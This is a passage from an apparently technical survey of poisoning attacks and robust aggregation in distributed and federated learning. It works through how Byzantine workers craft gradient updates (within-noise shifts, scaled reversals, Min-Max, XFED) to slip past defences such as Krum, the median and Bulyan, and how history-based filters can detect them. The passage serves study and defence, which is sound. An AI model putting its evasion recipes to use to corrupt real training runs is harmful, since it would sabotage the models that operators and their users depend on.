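Bulyan's first step, which selects n − 2f messages, makes the server more vulnerable. With 12 attackers among 51 workers, it selects 27 messages. If all 12 false messages pass, the attackers' share rises from 24 to 44 per cent. The attackers then need only two outliers among the 15 remaining honest workers, and the corrected formula gives a maximum shift of 1.11σ, compared with 0.36σ before selection. The first version's formula gives 1.45σ, close to the 1.5σ in the experiment.

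### Why Krum selects the false message

Krum selects the message with the closest neighbours, and the false message can have closer neighbours than any honest one. In each coordinate, the squared distance between two honest values averages 2σ², because both contain noise. If the attacker knows the honest mean, the false value is that mean plus a shift of zσ, with no noise of its own, so its squared distance from an honest value averages (1 + z²)σ². When z is below 1, the false message is therefore closer, on average, to the honest messages than they are to each other.

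At z = 1 the distances are equal. Krum compares only distances, so it doesn't detect that the false errors all point in the same direction.

Sending identical copies lowers a false message's score further. With 51 workers, ten of them Byzantine, Krum scores each message by adding up the squared distances to its 39 nearest neighbours. At z = 1, an honest message scores 39 × 2 = 78, in units of σ² per coordinate. A false message has nine copies at distance zero and 30 honest neighbours, so it scores 30 × 2 = 60, and Krum selects it because its score is lower.

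Baruch and colleagues point out that Krum outputs a single message, so only one worker has to send a false message, while a few others help to estimate the mean and the spread.

By the same arithmetic, the limit for 12 attackers among 51 workers is about z = 1.36. Baruch and colleagues report that Krum still selected the false message at z = 1.5, so the estimate is only a rough guide to real gradients.

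### The 2019 experiments

Baruch and colleagues ran their tests on two small image tasks. For MNIST, they trained a network with one hidden layer and nearly 80,000 parameters. For CIFAR-10, they trained a seven-layer network with about a million parameters. They recorded the best test accuracy reached at any time during training, so a run that peaked early and then got worse was still scored at its peak.

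They first measured how much shift a model could stand. All 51 workers added the same multiple of σ to every parameter, and the server took a plain average:

| Shift z of every worker | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST accuracy | 96.1% | 89.0% | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| CIFAR-10 accuracy | 59.6% | 28.4% | 20.9% | 17.5% |

A shift of half a standard deviation (σ) was enough to halve the accuracy on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on MNIST fell much less. Baruch and colleagues explain that on an easy task the workers' gradients quickly become similar, so σ is small and a shift of one σ is small too. On a harder task the gradients vary more, so an attacker can make a larger shift that stays within the noise.

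They then compared defences. On MNIST, with 12 attackers and z = 1.5, Krum did worst, followed by Bulyan and the trimmed mean, and the plain average did best. The order was the same on CIFAR-10, with 20 per cent attackers and z = 1. The drops in the table below are their results, while the shifts are estimates for bell-curve noise with ten attackers, assuming that Krum always selects a false message and that all ten pass Bulyan's first step.

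| Rule | Estimated shift of the output | Reported drop in accuracy | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.2σ | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.5σ | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 0.8σ | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 1.0σ | 66% | 20% |

The drops must be proportions of the 59.6 per cent accuracy that the model reached without an attack, since it could not lose 66 percentage points from there. If so, the two experiments agree quite well. Krum's 20 per cent is almost exactly the accuracy when every worker shifts by one σ, as expected if Krum selected the false message in nearly every round. The trimmed mean, with an estimated shift of 0.5σ, kept 33 per cent, close to the 28 per cent in the first experiment.

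Krum's accuracy fell by 33 per cent even when only 5 per cent of the workers were Byzantine, and 10 per cent of the workers could cause a major loss under any of the robust rules.

The published version by Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) adds CIFAR-100, a similar photograph collection with 100 classes, and reports that fewer than a quarter of the workers could cut accuracy by 50 per cent on all three datasets. The experiments still used small models and a single set-up, and one conference reviewer called them oversimplified. The same reviewer asked for a rule to predict when the attack breaks a given defence, which the formula for z does not provide.

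A second reviewer noted that Baruch and colleagues did not state in the submitted paper whether the 12 attackers in their experiments had seen only their own data.

### Why the plain average did best

The reason is that averaging dilutes the shift, as in the seven-worker example. When 24 per cent of the workers shift by 1.5σ, the average moves by only 0.24 × 1.5 = 0.36σ, whereas robust rules discard many of the honest values that would pull the output back. Baruch and colleagues describe the defences as consistently selecting Byzantine workers and discarding legitimate ones.

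Averaging is still unsafe, because a single worker can set the average to any value by sending a large enough message. Baruch and colleagues suggest a hybrid attack in which one Byzantine worker sends such a message and the other Byzantine workers send the within-noise shift. If the server averages, the first worker ruins the model. If it uses a robust rule, the rule rejects that worker's message but lets the others through, so the attacker doesn't have to know which kind of rule the server uses.

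The small shifts also hurt averaging, which lost 28 per cent of its accuracy on CIFAR-10. It was still the least bad choice, but the attack was aimed at other rules.

A server could try to keep most of the dilution that averaging provides by using Multi-Krum, which discards only the most extreme messages and averages the rest. If all 12 false messages were among the 39 it kept, the output would move by 12/39, or 31 per cent, of the shift, compared with 24 per cent for the plain average and 100 per cent for Krum. Baruch and colleagues did not test Multi-Krum.

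### What "undetected" means

In the first version of their paper, Baruch and colleagues claim that the attack goes unnoticed whichever defence the server chooses. The published abstract limits the attack to cases where the variance between workers' gradients is high enough, and describes it as one that "operates within the population variance". It still calls the attack undetected by existing defences, which is too broad. One reviewer objected that the claim held only for the defences the paper examined. Another pointed to DRACO, a 2018 method that has workers compute redundant gradients and makes no assumption about how large a false message must be. The conference's summary of the reviews added that some of the defeated methods may still be robust in the setting they were designed for.

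The experiments show that the tested rules failed to resist the attack. They could not have shown that the attackers were undetectable, because none of these rules is designed to identify attackers. One way a server could find them is to examine each worker's record over many rounds, which a later section covers.

Even a single round contains evidence of the attack. Twelve identical messages are suspicious, although the attackers could disguise them by adding a little noise to each. It is harder to hide that the errors in a message all go in the same direction. Suppose the server could measure each coordinate's deviation from the honest mean in standard deviations and add up the deviations for a million coordinates. If the coordinates were independent, an honest worker's total would typically be around 1,000 in either direction, because most deviations cancel. The total for a false message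 with z = 1 would be 1,000,000. Real coordinates are correlated, and the server doesn't know the honest mean, so the gap would be smaller in practice.

DnC, one of the defences that Zhang and colleagues tested, is designed to detect this kind of pattern. It takes a random sample of coordinates, finds the direction in which the workers' messages differ most, and discards the messages that lie furthest along it. On MNIST, with similar data on every worker and one gradient per round, DnC averaged 95.1 per cent accuracy across the attacks that aim to spoil the whole model, compared with 71.2 per cent for plain averaging and 70.4 per cent for Krum. These averages cover several attacks, so they do not show how well DnC handled the within-noise shift alone.

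Baruch and colleagues concede that a server will also notice when training fails to converge, and may block groups of workers to see what changes. They therefore consider preventing convergence less interesting than planting hidden triggers, for which they used shifts of only 0.2σ. A reviewer disagreed, giving the example of a company that sabotages a competitor's training and only wants it to fail.

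### The formula in later tests

Later researchers have often taken z from the formula, and the damage has varied widely. Zhang and colleagues averaged the attack's results over their defences and several training set-ups, half of which gave the workers differing data. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 95.1 to 57.6 per cent. On CIFAR-10 it fell only from 71.2 to 70.1 per cent, although CIFAR-10 had been the easier target in 2019. They attribute this to the small values of z that the formula produces and conclude that an attacker has to tune z by hand for each task.

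The formula is meant to find the largest shift that gives the attackers full control of the median, but the shifts that did damage in the 2019 experiments were about three to four times as large as the corrected limit. A test that uses the formula's value can therefore make a defence look stronger than it is.

With more attackers, the formula allows a larger shift. Li, Liu and Yi (2026), in *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication*, ran the attack with eight Byzantine workers out of 20. They chose z by the method of Baruch and colleagues, which gives 0.67 in the corrected form and 1.04 in the first. Their defence smooths each worker's gradients over time, mixes each message with its nearest neighbours, then takes a geometric median. With this defence, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 82.3 per cent without an attack to 68.6 per cent under attack. On FEMNIST,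 a collection of handwritten characters, accuracy fell by less than three percentage points.

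## Reversed gradients and the choice of their scale

In the reversed-gradient attack, attackers send −ε times the honest mean, so the whole shift is against the gradient, unlike in the within-noise attack. Xie and colleagues designed it to exploit a gap in the proofs then used to support robust rules. Those proofs bounded the distance between the server's output and the honest mean, but an output can be close to the honest mean and still point the wrong way.

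Let g be the true gradient and u the vector that the server computes from the messages. A step with a small learning rate γ changes the loss by about −γ⟨g, u⟩, where the inner product ⟨g, u⟩ is the sum of gⱼuⱼ over all parameters. The loss falls if the inner product is positive and rises if it is negative. A simple identity links it to distance:

2⟨g, u⟩ = ‖g‖² + ‖u‖² − ‖u − g‖².

The step is therefore sure to reduce the loss as long as the error ‖u − g‖ is smaller than ‖g‖. Suppose a rule guarantees an error of at most 0.1 on a single parameter. If the true gradient is 0.40, the output lies between 0.30 and 0.50, and the step reduces the loss. Once the true gradient has dropped to 0.04, the output can be anywhere from −0.06 to 0.14, and the step may increase the loss.

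Xie and colleagues accept the earlier proofs as correct but argue that they are not enough. They propose that a rule should also keep the expected inner product between its output and the true gradient from ever being negative. Passing this test doesn't guarantee progress, since a rule that always output zero would pass. The lower bounds on error given earlier also mean that no rule can guarantee progress all the way to the minimum. Reversal very close to the minimum is therefore another way to describe an error floor, and what matters in practice is how early in training reversal can start.

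### When a plain average reverses

For a plain average, the answer is exact. The n − f honest messages add up to (n − f) times the honest mean, and the f false ones add up to −fε times the honest mean. The server's average is therefore

(n − f − fε)/n × honest mean.

The average gradient reverses when the attack's scale ε exceeds (n − f)/f, where n is the number of workers and f is the number that are Byzantine. With 10 workers, four of them Byzantine, the threshold is 6/4 = 1.5. With 25 workers, 12 of them Byzantine, it is 13/12, or about 1.08. The threshold rises as the Byzantine share falls, reaching 4 when a fifth of the workers are Byzantine and 99 when one per cent are.

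Below the threshold, the attack only shortens the step. If two of ten workers are attackers and use ε = 0.5, the server gets 70 per cent of the honest mean. This slows training, but a higher learning rate would make up for most of the slowdown.

### Large reversals against the median

Xie and colleagues analyse the median in the worst case, where f of the n = 2f + 1 workers are attackers. Suppose the honest workers' values for some parameter have a positive mean. If all f attackers send values below the lowest honest value, that honest value becomes the median, and the attack succeeds if it is negative.

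In one example, three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of all five values is −0.1.

The theorem states that suitable false messages make the expected inner product negative if, for every parameter j,

|gⱼ| < σ/√(n − f − 1),

where σ is a lower bound on the noise in each parameter. For 25 workers and 12 attackers the limit is 0.29σ.

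As stated, the theorem is not quite true, because it ignores the shape of the noise. Suppose each honest value is 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. The mean of 0.01 is below the limit for 25 workers, which is about 0.029, but 12 attackers can't make the median negative because no honest value is negative. If the noise follows a bell curve, however, the limit is much too low. The lowest of 13 honest values is on average 1.67σ below the mean, so the attack can reverse any parameter whose true gradient is smaller than 1.67σ.

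This limit is generous to the attackers. At the ImageNet noise levels quoted earlier, with 1,000 images per worker, the typical gradient of a parameter is about 0.7σ at the start of training and 0.1σ later on. If nearly half the workers were attackers, they could reverse the median from the start. With five attackers among 25 workers, the median would be the eighth-lowest of 20 honest values, only about 0.3σ below the mean, so the attackers could not reverse it until the gradient had shrunk.

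### Small reversals against Krum

Krum discards distant messages, so a false message has to stay close to the honest ones. In an example from Xie and colleagues, six honest workers send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, with a mean of about 0.22, and three attackers all send −0.1. Krum scores each message by the sum of its squared distances to its four nearest neighbours and selects the message with the lowest score. Each false message has two copies at distance zero, and its nearest honest neighbours are 0 and 0.02, so its score is 0.1² + 0.12² = 0.0244. The best honest score is 0.0304, for the worker that sent 0. Krum therefore outputs −0.1, which has the opposite sign to the honest mean and is a little under half its size.

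If the three attackers sent −1 instead, their score would be 2.04, and Krum would choose the honest 0.14, whose score is 0.106.

The theorem for Krum covers the case n = 2f + 3, where the attackers are as numerous as Krum's own proof allows. Write m for the length of the honest mean. The theorem has four conditions:

- every honest message lies within a distance m of the honest mean;
- any two honest messages are at least some distance β apart;
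- the false message is short enough that εm ≤ β;
- there are enough honest workers: n − f > 2(ε + 2)²/ε² + 2.

The proof compares the Krum scores of false and honest messages, where a message's score is the sum of its squared distances to its f + 1 nearest neighbours. For a false message, f − 1 of these neighbours are identical copies at distance zero, and the other two are honest messages at most (2 + ε)m away, so its score is at most 2(2 + ε)²m². An honest message has no neighbour closer than εm, so its score is at least (f + 1)ε²m². Only the honest bound grows with the number of workers, so in a large enough group the false messages have the lowest score and Krum selects one of them.

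The number of honest workers the proof requires rises as ε shrinks, from more than 20 for ε = 1 to more than 52 for ε = 0.5 and more than 884 for ε = 0.1. Xie and colleagues point out that these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and in their experiments Krum failed with only 14 honest workers.

The first condition also restricts the theorem to training in which the noise is no longer than the honest mean. That stops being true near convergence, but Krum gets weaker there, not stronger. Let s be the typical length of the noise in an honest message. Two honest messages are then about √2·s apart, while the squared distance from a false message to an honest one is about (1 + ε)²m² + s². For 25 workers and 11 attackers, Krum counts 12 neighbours. A false message has ten copies of itself and two honest neighbours, and it gets the lowest score if

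1 + ε < 3.3 × s/m.

Krum accepts reversals up to ε ≈ 3.7 if the noise is 1.4 times as long as the honest mean, and up to ε ≈ 32 if it is ten times as long. These are rough estimates that treat the noise in different parameters as independent, but they show that whether Krum accepts a reversal depends on its size relative to the noise.

### The CIFAR-10 tests

Xie and colleagues tested both predictions on CIFAR-10 with a five-layer image classifier, 25 workers and batches of 50 images. They started the attack after training had made some progress, and averaged ten runs of each experiment.

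| Rule | Attackers | ε | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 12 | 10 | Failed |
| Median | 12 | 0.1 | Failed |
| Median | 12 | 0 | Stopped making progress |
| Median | 12 | −10 | Trained successfully |
| Krum | 11 | 0.1, 0.5 and 1 | Failed |
| Krum | 11 | 10 | Trained successfully |

A negative ε means that the attackers exaggerate the honest mean without reversing it, which did the median no harm in this test.

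The result for ε = 0 surprised Xie and colleagues, who suggest that such messages increase the variance of training. A more direct explanation comes from the sorted list. Twelve workers send exactly zero, so the median is zero if the 13 honest values include at least one negative and one positive. In a noisy run, this holds for most parameters, so the model barely moves. By the same reasoning, ε = 0.1 makes the median −0.1 times the honest mean wherever some honest value is lower. A larger ε moves the median further, until it reaches the lowest honest value.

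Blanchard and colleagues had already tested Krum against a reversed gradient and found that it withstood the attack. But their attacker scaled the reversed vector to a large length, the one version that Krum is good at rejecting. The first test of the median was also favorable to it. Yin and colleagues simulated attackers by changing the labels on their training images, and Xie and colleagues think the resulting gradients very likely fell on both sides of the honest ones and partly cancelled each other.

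### Searching for the largest scale a rule accepts

An attacker who knows the rule doesn't have to guess ε. In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) treat the choice of ε as an optimisation problem. They study federated learning, in which the workers are phones or organisations that keep their data to themselves and send the server updated models.

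Let w be the model the server would compute without an attack, and w′ the model it computes with one. Let s be a list of signs, +1 for each parameter that would have increased in this round and −1 for each that would have decreased. The attacker chooses its messages to maximise

sᵀ(w − w′),

the total amount by which the attack pushes parameters back against their honest direction.

Against Krum, Fang and colleagues simplify this to a search for one number, λ. The false model is the previous global model minus λs, so every parameter moves by λ in the wrong direction. The attacker computes an upper limit for λ, runs Krum on the resulting messages, and halves λ until Krum selects the false model. The other attackers send near-copies of this model to improve its score.

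Attackers don't need to search for a scale against the median and the trimmed mean. Any values beyond the most extreme honest one do the maximum damage, so the attackers draw theirs from just beyond it to avoid standing out. If they can see only their own workers' data, they use it to estimate the mean and standard deviation, then choose values three to four standard deviations from the mean. This is at least twice the distance that Baruch and colleagues used. A server that examined whole messages should notice it, but the median and the trimmed mean treat each coordinate separately.

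The tests had 100 workers, 20 of them Byzantine. For a neural network trained on MNIST, the share of test images that the final model got wrong was:

| Rule | No attack | Attackers see only their own workers | Attackers see everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 11% | 75% | 77% |
| Trimmed mean | 6% | 14% | 23% |
| Median | 6% | 28% | 32% |

On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in ten classes, Krum's error rose from 16 to about 90 per cent, no better than guessing. Seeing the honest workers' messages helped the attacker surprisingly little against Krum. It helped more against the trimmed mean, especially for a simple linear classifier on MNIST, where it raised the error from 23 to 52 per cent.

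Fang and colleagues also tried false messages drawn at random from a bell curve fitted to the workers' own messages. These were about the size of honest messages but had no consistent direction, and the error rates on MNIST hardly changed. When the researchers designed the attack to maximise the distance between w and w′ without regard to direction, it still worked on Krum but was much weaker against the median and the trimmed mean.

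### Staying as close as honest messages are to each other

In 2021, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, removed the need to know the rule. They reasoned that any robust rule has to tolerate messages that are no further from the honest group than its own members are. Their attackers all send

honest mean + γ·p,

where p is a harmful direction, and they look for the largest γ that satisfies a limit on distance. The two versions of the attack differ in the limit:

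- Min-Max: the distance from the false message to any honest message must not exceed the largest distance between two honest messages.
- Min-Sum: the sum of squared distances from the false message to all honest messages must not exceed the largest such sum for an honest message.

Attackers usually set p to the reversed honest mean, scaled to length 1. They can also use only the signs of that mean, or the negative of each parameter's standard deviation, which gives a shift within the noise.

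With the first choice, Min-Max is a reversed-gradient attack that recalculates its scale in every round. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FedReview*, write out the conversion, which is ε = γ/m − 1, with m again the length of the honest mean. In a model with many parameters and independent noise of length s, the limit on distance works out at γ ≈ s, and so

ε ≈ s/m − 1.

If the noise is ten times as long as the honest mean, the attackers can use ε ≈ 9. If the noise is shorter than the honest mean, ε is negative and the false message doesn't reverse the gradient. For the version based on standard deviations, the same limit gives z ≈ 1.

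The five honest workers from earlier sent 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. These values are at most 0.4 apart, so Min-Max allows a false value no lower than 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8, and Min-Sum gives the same limit here. Two attackers who send 0.8 pull the median from 1.0 to 0.9. Now suppose the gradient shrinks to 0.1 while the noise stays the same, so the honest values are −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Both rules then allow −0.1, which is a full reversal with ε = 1, and two attackers who send it pull the median from 0.1 to zero.

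Shejwalkar and Houmansadr compared the attacks on CIFAR-10 when attackers could not see the honest workers' gradients. The attack by Fang and colleagues reduced accuracy by 11.8 percentage points, and the within-noise shift reduced it by 30.0. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's own attacks reduced it by 45.6 points when the attackers knew the aggregation rule and by 44.5 when they did not. They argue that the attack by Fang and colleagues solves its optimisation problem poorly, and that it had looked strong because it was tested on workers whose data had been made artificially different.

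They also designed DnC, the filter from the previous section that examines the direction of messages. It cut the worst loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 36.8 to 6.1 points, and the attack that harmed it most was one they had tailored to it. A server that examines direction as well as distance can evidently detect attacks that stay within the honest spread.

### Why Min-Max can be too timid

The noise limits the strength of Min-Max. Zheng and colleagues found that it did little damage, even against a plain average, when workers trained for five passes over their own data before sending an update, as is common in federated learning. On Purchase-100, a data set of shopping records in 100 classes, they measured a scale ε between −1 and 2, while an attack needed a scale above 2 to have a serious effect.

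A likely reason is that long local training averages out the noise. Over k steps, the shared part of the workers' updates grows roughly in proportion to k, while independent noise grows only like √k. In this experiment each worker took about 80 steps per round, which would reduce the ratio of noise to signal about ninefold. The true reduction was probably smaller, because each worker went through the same 500 examples five times. But any reduction makes honest updates more alike and leaves Min-Max less room to deviate from them.

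With a fixed and larger scale, the attack worked again. One client in five was Byzantine, and the server drew ten of the 100 clients in each round. Final accuracy on Purchase-100 was:

| Rule | No attack | ε = 3 | ε = 4 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 85.5% | 62.3% | 18.4% | 0.4% |
| Multi-Krum | 81.7% | 26.3% | 27.5% | 14.3% |
| Median | 85.3% | 48.6% | 42.2% | 37.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 84.7% | 63.2% | 57.8% | 52.1% |

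The first row closely follows the formula for averaging. With a fifth of the clients Byzantine, the threshold is ε = 4, where the expected step is zero. At ε = 3 the server's step is on average a fifth of the honest step, and the model learns slowly. At ε = 5 the expected step points backwards.

At ε = 3, the average also did much better than Multi-Krum and the median. Zheng and colleagues' explanation is that robust rules also discard honest values, which applied to the within-noise shift too. None of the standard rules worked well at ε = 5. On CIFAR-10, all four had an accuracy of 10 or 11 per cent, about the level of guessing. Zheng and colleagues propose a defence in which other clients test each update on their own data, and it kept accuracy at 84.6 per cent in the same setting.

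### How many attackers there would really be

All these experiments give the attacker a large share of the workers. In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, some of them from Google, consider this unrealistic for products that train on people's phones. Google's keyboard app has about a billion installations, so an attacker with a quarter of them would control 250 million devices. At their assumed price of $25 per phone, buying that many would cost over $6 billion. They estimate that an attacker who alters updates directly could realistically control at most 0.01 per cent of the devices, and that one who only tampers with training data could reach 0.1 per cent.

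With a robust rule, attacks at those levels lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point on three data sets. Shejwalkar and colleagues also ran a test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1 per cent of the clients Byzantine, to see whether damage would build up slowly. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected. Norm bounding, a much simpler defence that shrinks any update longer than a set length and then takes a plain average, lost less than five points.

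Simply reversing the gradient can be enough to defeat training if enough workers do it. Suppose the limit on a message's length is the typical length of an honest update, and the noise is ten times as long as the honest mean. A reversed message of that length is about −10 times the honest mean, so ε ≈ 10. If one worker in a hundred sends it, the average is still 0.99 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.89 times the honest mean. If one worker in five sends it, the average is 0.8 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2 times the honest mean, and training moves the model in the wrong direction. The disagreement over defences is therefore largely about δ, the fraction of workers that attack.

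Shejwalkar and colleagues go further and conclude that even a plain average is robust in practice, but this claim is weaker. Against an average, their attackers send an enormous update that ruins the model in one round, and the average is robust mainly because attackers are seldom selected. If the server picks 50 clients at random and 0.01 per cent are Byzantine, only about one round in 200 includes an attacker. Shejwalkar and colleagues also score each run by the best accuracy it reached, so a model that was good before the first false update arrived counts as a success. That is reasonable if the server keeps old versions of the model and notices the collapse. For FEMNIST with 0.01 per cent attackers, they also report inconsistent figures, with a drop from 83.4 to 73.4 per cent in the introduction but a drop of about two points in the results section.

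They argue that contracts and professional security make direct tampering unlikely when a few dozen banks or hospitals train a model together. Even if such attacks are rare, one compromised worker among 20 still makes up five per cent of every round. In open projects such as Covenant-72B, an attacker can join with its own machines, so the cost of breaking into other people's phones is no obstacle. The study also assumes that the operator can keep out fake participants, which is the main difficulty in an open system.

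### Recent benchmarks and attackers who do not coordinate

The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues puts the attacks side by side, again averaged over its defences and training set-ups:

| Attack | Accuracy on MNIST | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 71.2% |
| Honest mean reversed | 56.4% | 65.5% |
| Min-Max | 60.3% | 65.7% |
| Min-Sum | 57.3% | 65.7% |
| Fang and colleagues' attack, Krum version | 60.9% | 50.5% |
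| Each attacker reverses its own gradient | 57.9% | 54.2% |
| Random noise | 66.5% | 50.3% |

On MNIST, crude attacks other than random noise did as well as refined ones. On CIFAR-10, random noise and simple reversal beat Min-Max by more than ten points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that trying too hard to evade detection makes an attack less effective. But the averages favour crude attacks because they include defences with no protection against large messages. The ranking could be quite different against a server known to use a good robust rule.

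The detailed results partly support Zheng and colleagues. When workers had similar data and trained for several steps per round, Min-Max lowered accuracy on MNIST only from 98.5 to 91.4 per cent. Accuracy fell to 35.2 per cent when their data differed, even with several local steps, because honest updates were much further apart and the limit on distance was therefore looser.

Most of these attacks also require the Byzantine workers to share what they know and agree on a message. In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) consider this impractical at scale. An attacker controlling a fifth of a system with a million participants would have to coordinate 200,000 devices, and the server used to do so would be easy to detect and shut down. In their attack, malware on each device works alone. It computes an honest update from local data and then adds a vector in exactly the opposite direction.

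It is hard to choose the length of that push without seeing anyone else's update. XFED estimates it from the global models the server has sent out so far. For each parameter, it takes the median of the past changes and adds four times their typical deviation from that median. The length of the resulting vector is the length of the push. The method assumes that after enough rounds, successive global models differ by about as much as honest workers' models do.

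On MNIST, with a fifth of the workers Byzantine, the attacks reduced accuracy by the following number of percentage points:

| Defence | XFED | Min-Max | Fang and colleagues | Within-noise shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 81.4 | 17.7 | 85.2 | 5.0 |
| Median | 12.2 | 11.4 | 14.3 | 8.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 15.2 | 13.6 | 21.3 | 6.9 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.5 | 9.1 | 11.9 | 7.7 |
| FLAME | 79.2 | 34.1 | not tested | 11.3 |
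| FLTrust | 7.4 | 8.3 | not tested | 7.4 |

FLAME groups updates by direction, limits their length and adds noise. It did far worse against XFED than the plain median. FLTrust compares each update with one that the server computes on a small trusted data set, and it was the only defence that remained effective throughout. Mouri and colleagues object that a server in federated learning is not supposed to hold any of the clients' data, but this restriction does not apply to a company that trains on its own data.

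They also state that XFED beats every earlier attack in almost all cases, which is too strong for the simple rules. Against the median on CIFAR-10, XFED caused a drop of 26 points, while the attack by Fang and colleagues caused a drop of 35. Having each device work alone also doesn't answer the objection about numbers, because the attacker doesn't have to coordinate 200,000 devices but still has to infect them.

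In that test, the attack from *PoisonedFL* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) did the most damage to the median, at 38 points. The paper attributes the weakness of earlier attacks to inconsistency between rounds rather than to scale. The Byzantine workers in those attacks agree with each other within a round, but their pushes in different rounds can partly cancel out.

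## Small shifts that add up over many rounds

An attack's damage can depend more on whether its errors add up from round to round than on its size in any one round. Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, tested this with a version of the within-noise shift in which the attackers shift every parameter up in one round and down by the same number of standard deviations in the next. Each message is as far from the honest mean as in the ordinary attack, but the errors cancel. Training with the trimmed mean converged normally under this version, although the ordinary attack damages it badly.

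The ordinary attack's shifts add up almost automatically. The standard deviations that set them change slowly, so each shift points in nearly the same direction as the last. On CIFAR-10, the cosine similarity between shifts in consecutive rounds averaged 0.94, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

A shift has to keep its direction to build up in the model, but it then also builds up in the attacker's own record.

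### Why a steady shift outgrows the noise

Suppose a server adds up a worker's deviations from the honest mean for one parameter over T rounds. An honest worker's deviations have a typical size of σ and random signs, so they partly cancel, and their total is typically about √T·σ. An attacker who shifts by zσ in the same direction every round has a total of T·zσ, which is z√T times the honest total.

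For z = 0.3, which is well hidden in a single round, the totals are:

| Rounds T | Attacker's total shift | Typical honest total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3σ | 1σ | 0.3 |
| 11 | 3.3σ | 3.3σ | 1 |
| 100 | 30σ | 10σ | 3 |
| 1,100 | 330σ | 33σ | 10 |

The ratio of the accumulated shift to the accumulated noise reaches r after (r/z)² rounds, so an attacker who makes each round's shift ten times smaller stays hidden a hundred times longer. With z = 0.03, the accumulated shift takes about 1,100 rounds to equal the accumulated noise and about 111,000 to reach ten times it.

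For a single parameter, a ratio of 1 is not enough to identify an attacker, because many honest workers have totals that large. With a million independent parameters, a ratio slightly above 1 would be enough, because honest workers' totals would all be at almost the same distance from the honest mean. Correlation between parameters would call for a wider margin, as with the single-round test described earlier.

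In practice, the server can compare the workers' totals with each other instead of with the honest mean. SafeguardSGD, covered in the next section, does this with thresholds that grow like √T (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020, *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*).

### A limit on rules that ignore who sent what

None of the aggregation rules described so far keeps such records, and Karimireddy and colleagues proved that not having them limits how well the rules can perform. Their theorem covers every method whose result would stay the same if the messages were shuffled among the workers in each round. This includes all memoryless rules, such as the median, Krum and Bulyan, as well as methods in which the server stores its own past outputs but not which worker sent which message.

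The theorem concerns strongly convex (bowl-shaped) problems, and the number μ measures how steep the bowl is. At a distance r from the minimum, the loss is at least ½μr² above its lowest value. For any method of this kind, there is a strongly convex problem on which the expected loss stays above the minimum by at least a constant times

δσ²/μ,

however long training runs.

The earlier argument was that a server can't tell honest extreme values from false ones. The proof extends this to many rounds by constructing two problems that look the same to the server but have different solutions. Suppose there are 100 workers, up to 24 may be Byzantine, and the model has one parameter x, with σ = 1 and μ = 1.

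- In the first problem, all workers are honest. Each one sends x − 5 with probability 4 per cent and x otherwise. The average gradient is x − 0.2, so the loss is lowest at x = 0.2.
- In the second problem, the honest workers always send x, so the loss is lowest at x = 0. In each round, about four of the 24 attackers send x − 5, copying the random numbers of the first problem, and the rest send x.

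In both cases the server receives about 96 copies of x and four of x − 5. The best compromise between the two solutions is x = 0.1, which leaves the loss 0.005 above the minimum in each case. More rounds do not help, because the server only receives more of the same ambiguous messages. In a bowl half as steep, the two solutions are twice as far apart and the compromise leaves the loss 0.01 above the minimum, which is why μ is in the denominator.

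A server that records which worker sent what can distinguish the two problems. After 100 rounds of either one, it has received about 400 copies of x − 5. In the first problem, all 100 workers sent them, about four each. In the second, only the attackers sent them, about 17 each.

This works only if the attackers keep the same identities. If they could take over different workers in every round, the 400 copies would be spread evenly in the second problem too. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that the bound would then apply to every algorithm, with or without memory. They suggest that operators register all participants in advance, so an attacker can't return under a new name.

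The proof also requires enough attackers to copy the rare values in every round. The condition is δn ≥ 4(1 + log t) for t rounds, or about 41 attackers for 10,000 rounds. This is conservative, since 24 attackers would almost always be enough in the example.

### Where the error floor comes from

The same floor follows from balancing the attackers' bias against the true gradient. Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024) explain in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* that attackers can hide a bias of order √δ·σ in each round's output. As this bias pushes the model away from the minimum, the true gradient grows until it cancels the bias. For a quadratic loss with curvature μ, the gradient at distance r from the minimum is μr, so the model settles at r = √δ·σ/μ, where the loss is ½μr² = δσ²/(2μ) above its minimum.

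The theorem describes a worst case with deliberately lopsided noise, and its loss is strongly convex, unlike a neural network's. With bell-curve noise, the smaller error of about δσ described earlier applies, and the floor falls to the order of δ²σ²/μ. That floor is still above zero, and more rounds don't lower it.

Larger batches would lower the floor by reducing σ, but Dorfman and colleagues calculate that the batch size would have to grow in proportion to T, so each worker would compute on the order of T² example gradients in total. For 10,000 rounds, that is 100 million gradients instead of 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

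### Worker momentum

Averaging each worker's gradients over time reduces the noise without larger batches. With worker momentum, worker i keeps a running average mᵢ and sends it in place of its latest gradient gᵢ. Each round has four steps:

1. The server sends the current parameters to the workers.
2. Each honest worker computes a gradient and updates its average: mᵢ ← (1 − β)·gᵢ + β·mᵢ.
3. Each honest worker sends mᵢ, while Byzantine workers send anything they like.
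4. The server applies a robust rule to the messages and takes a step with the result.

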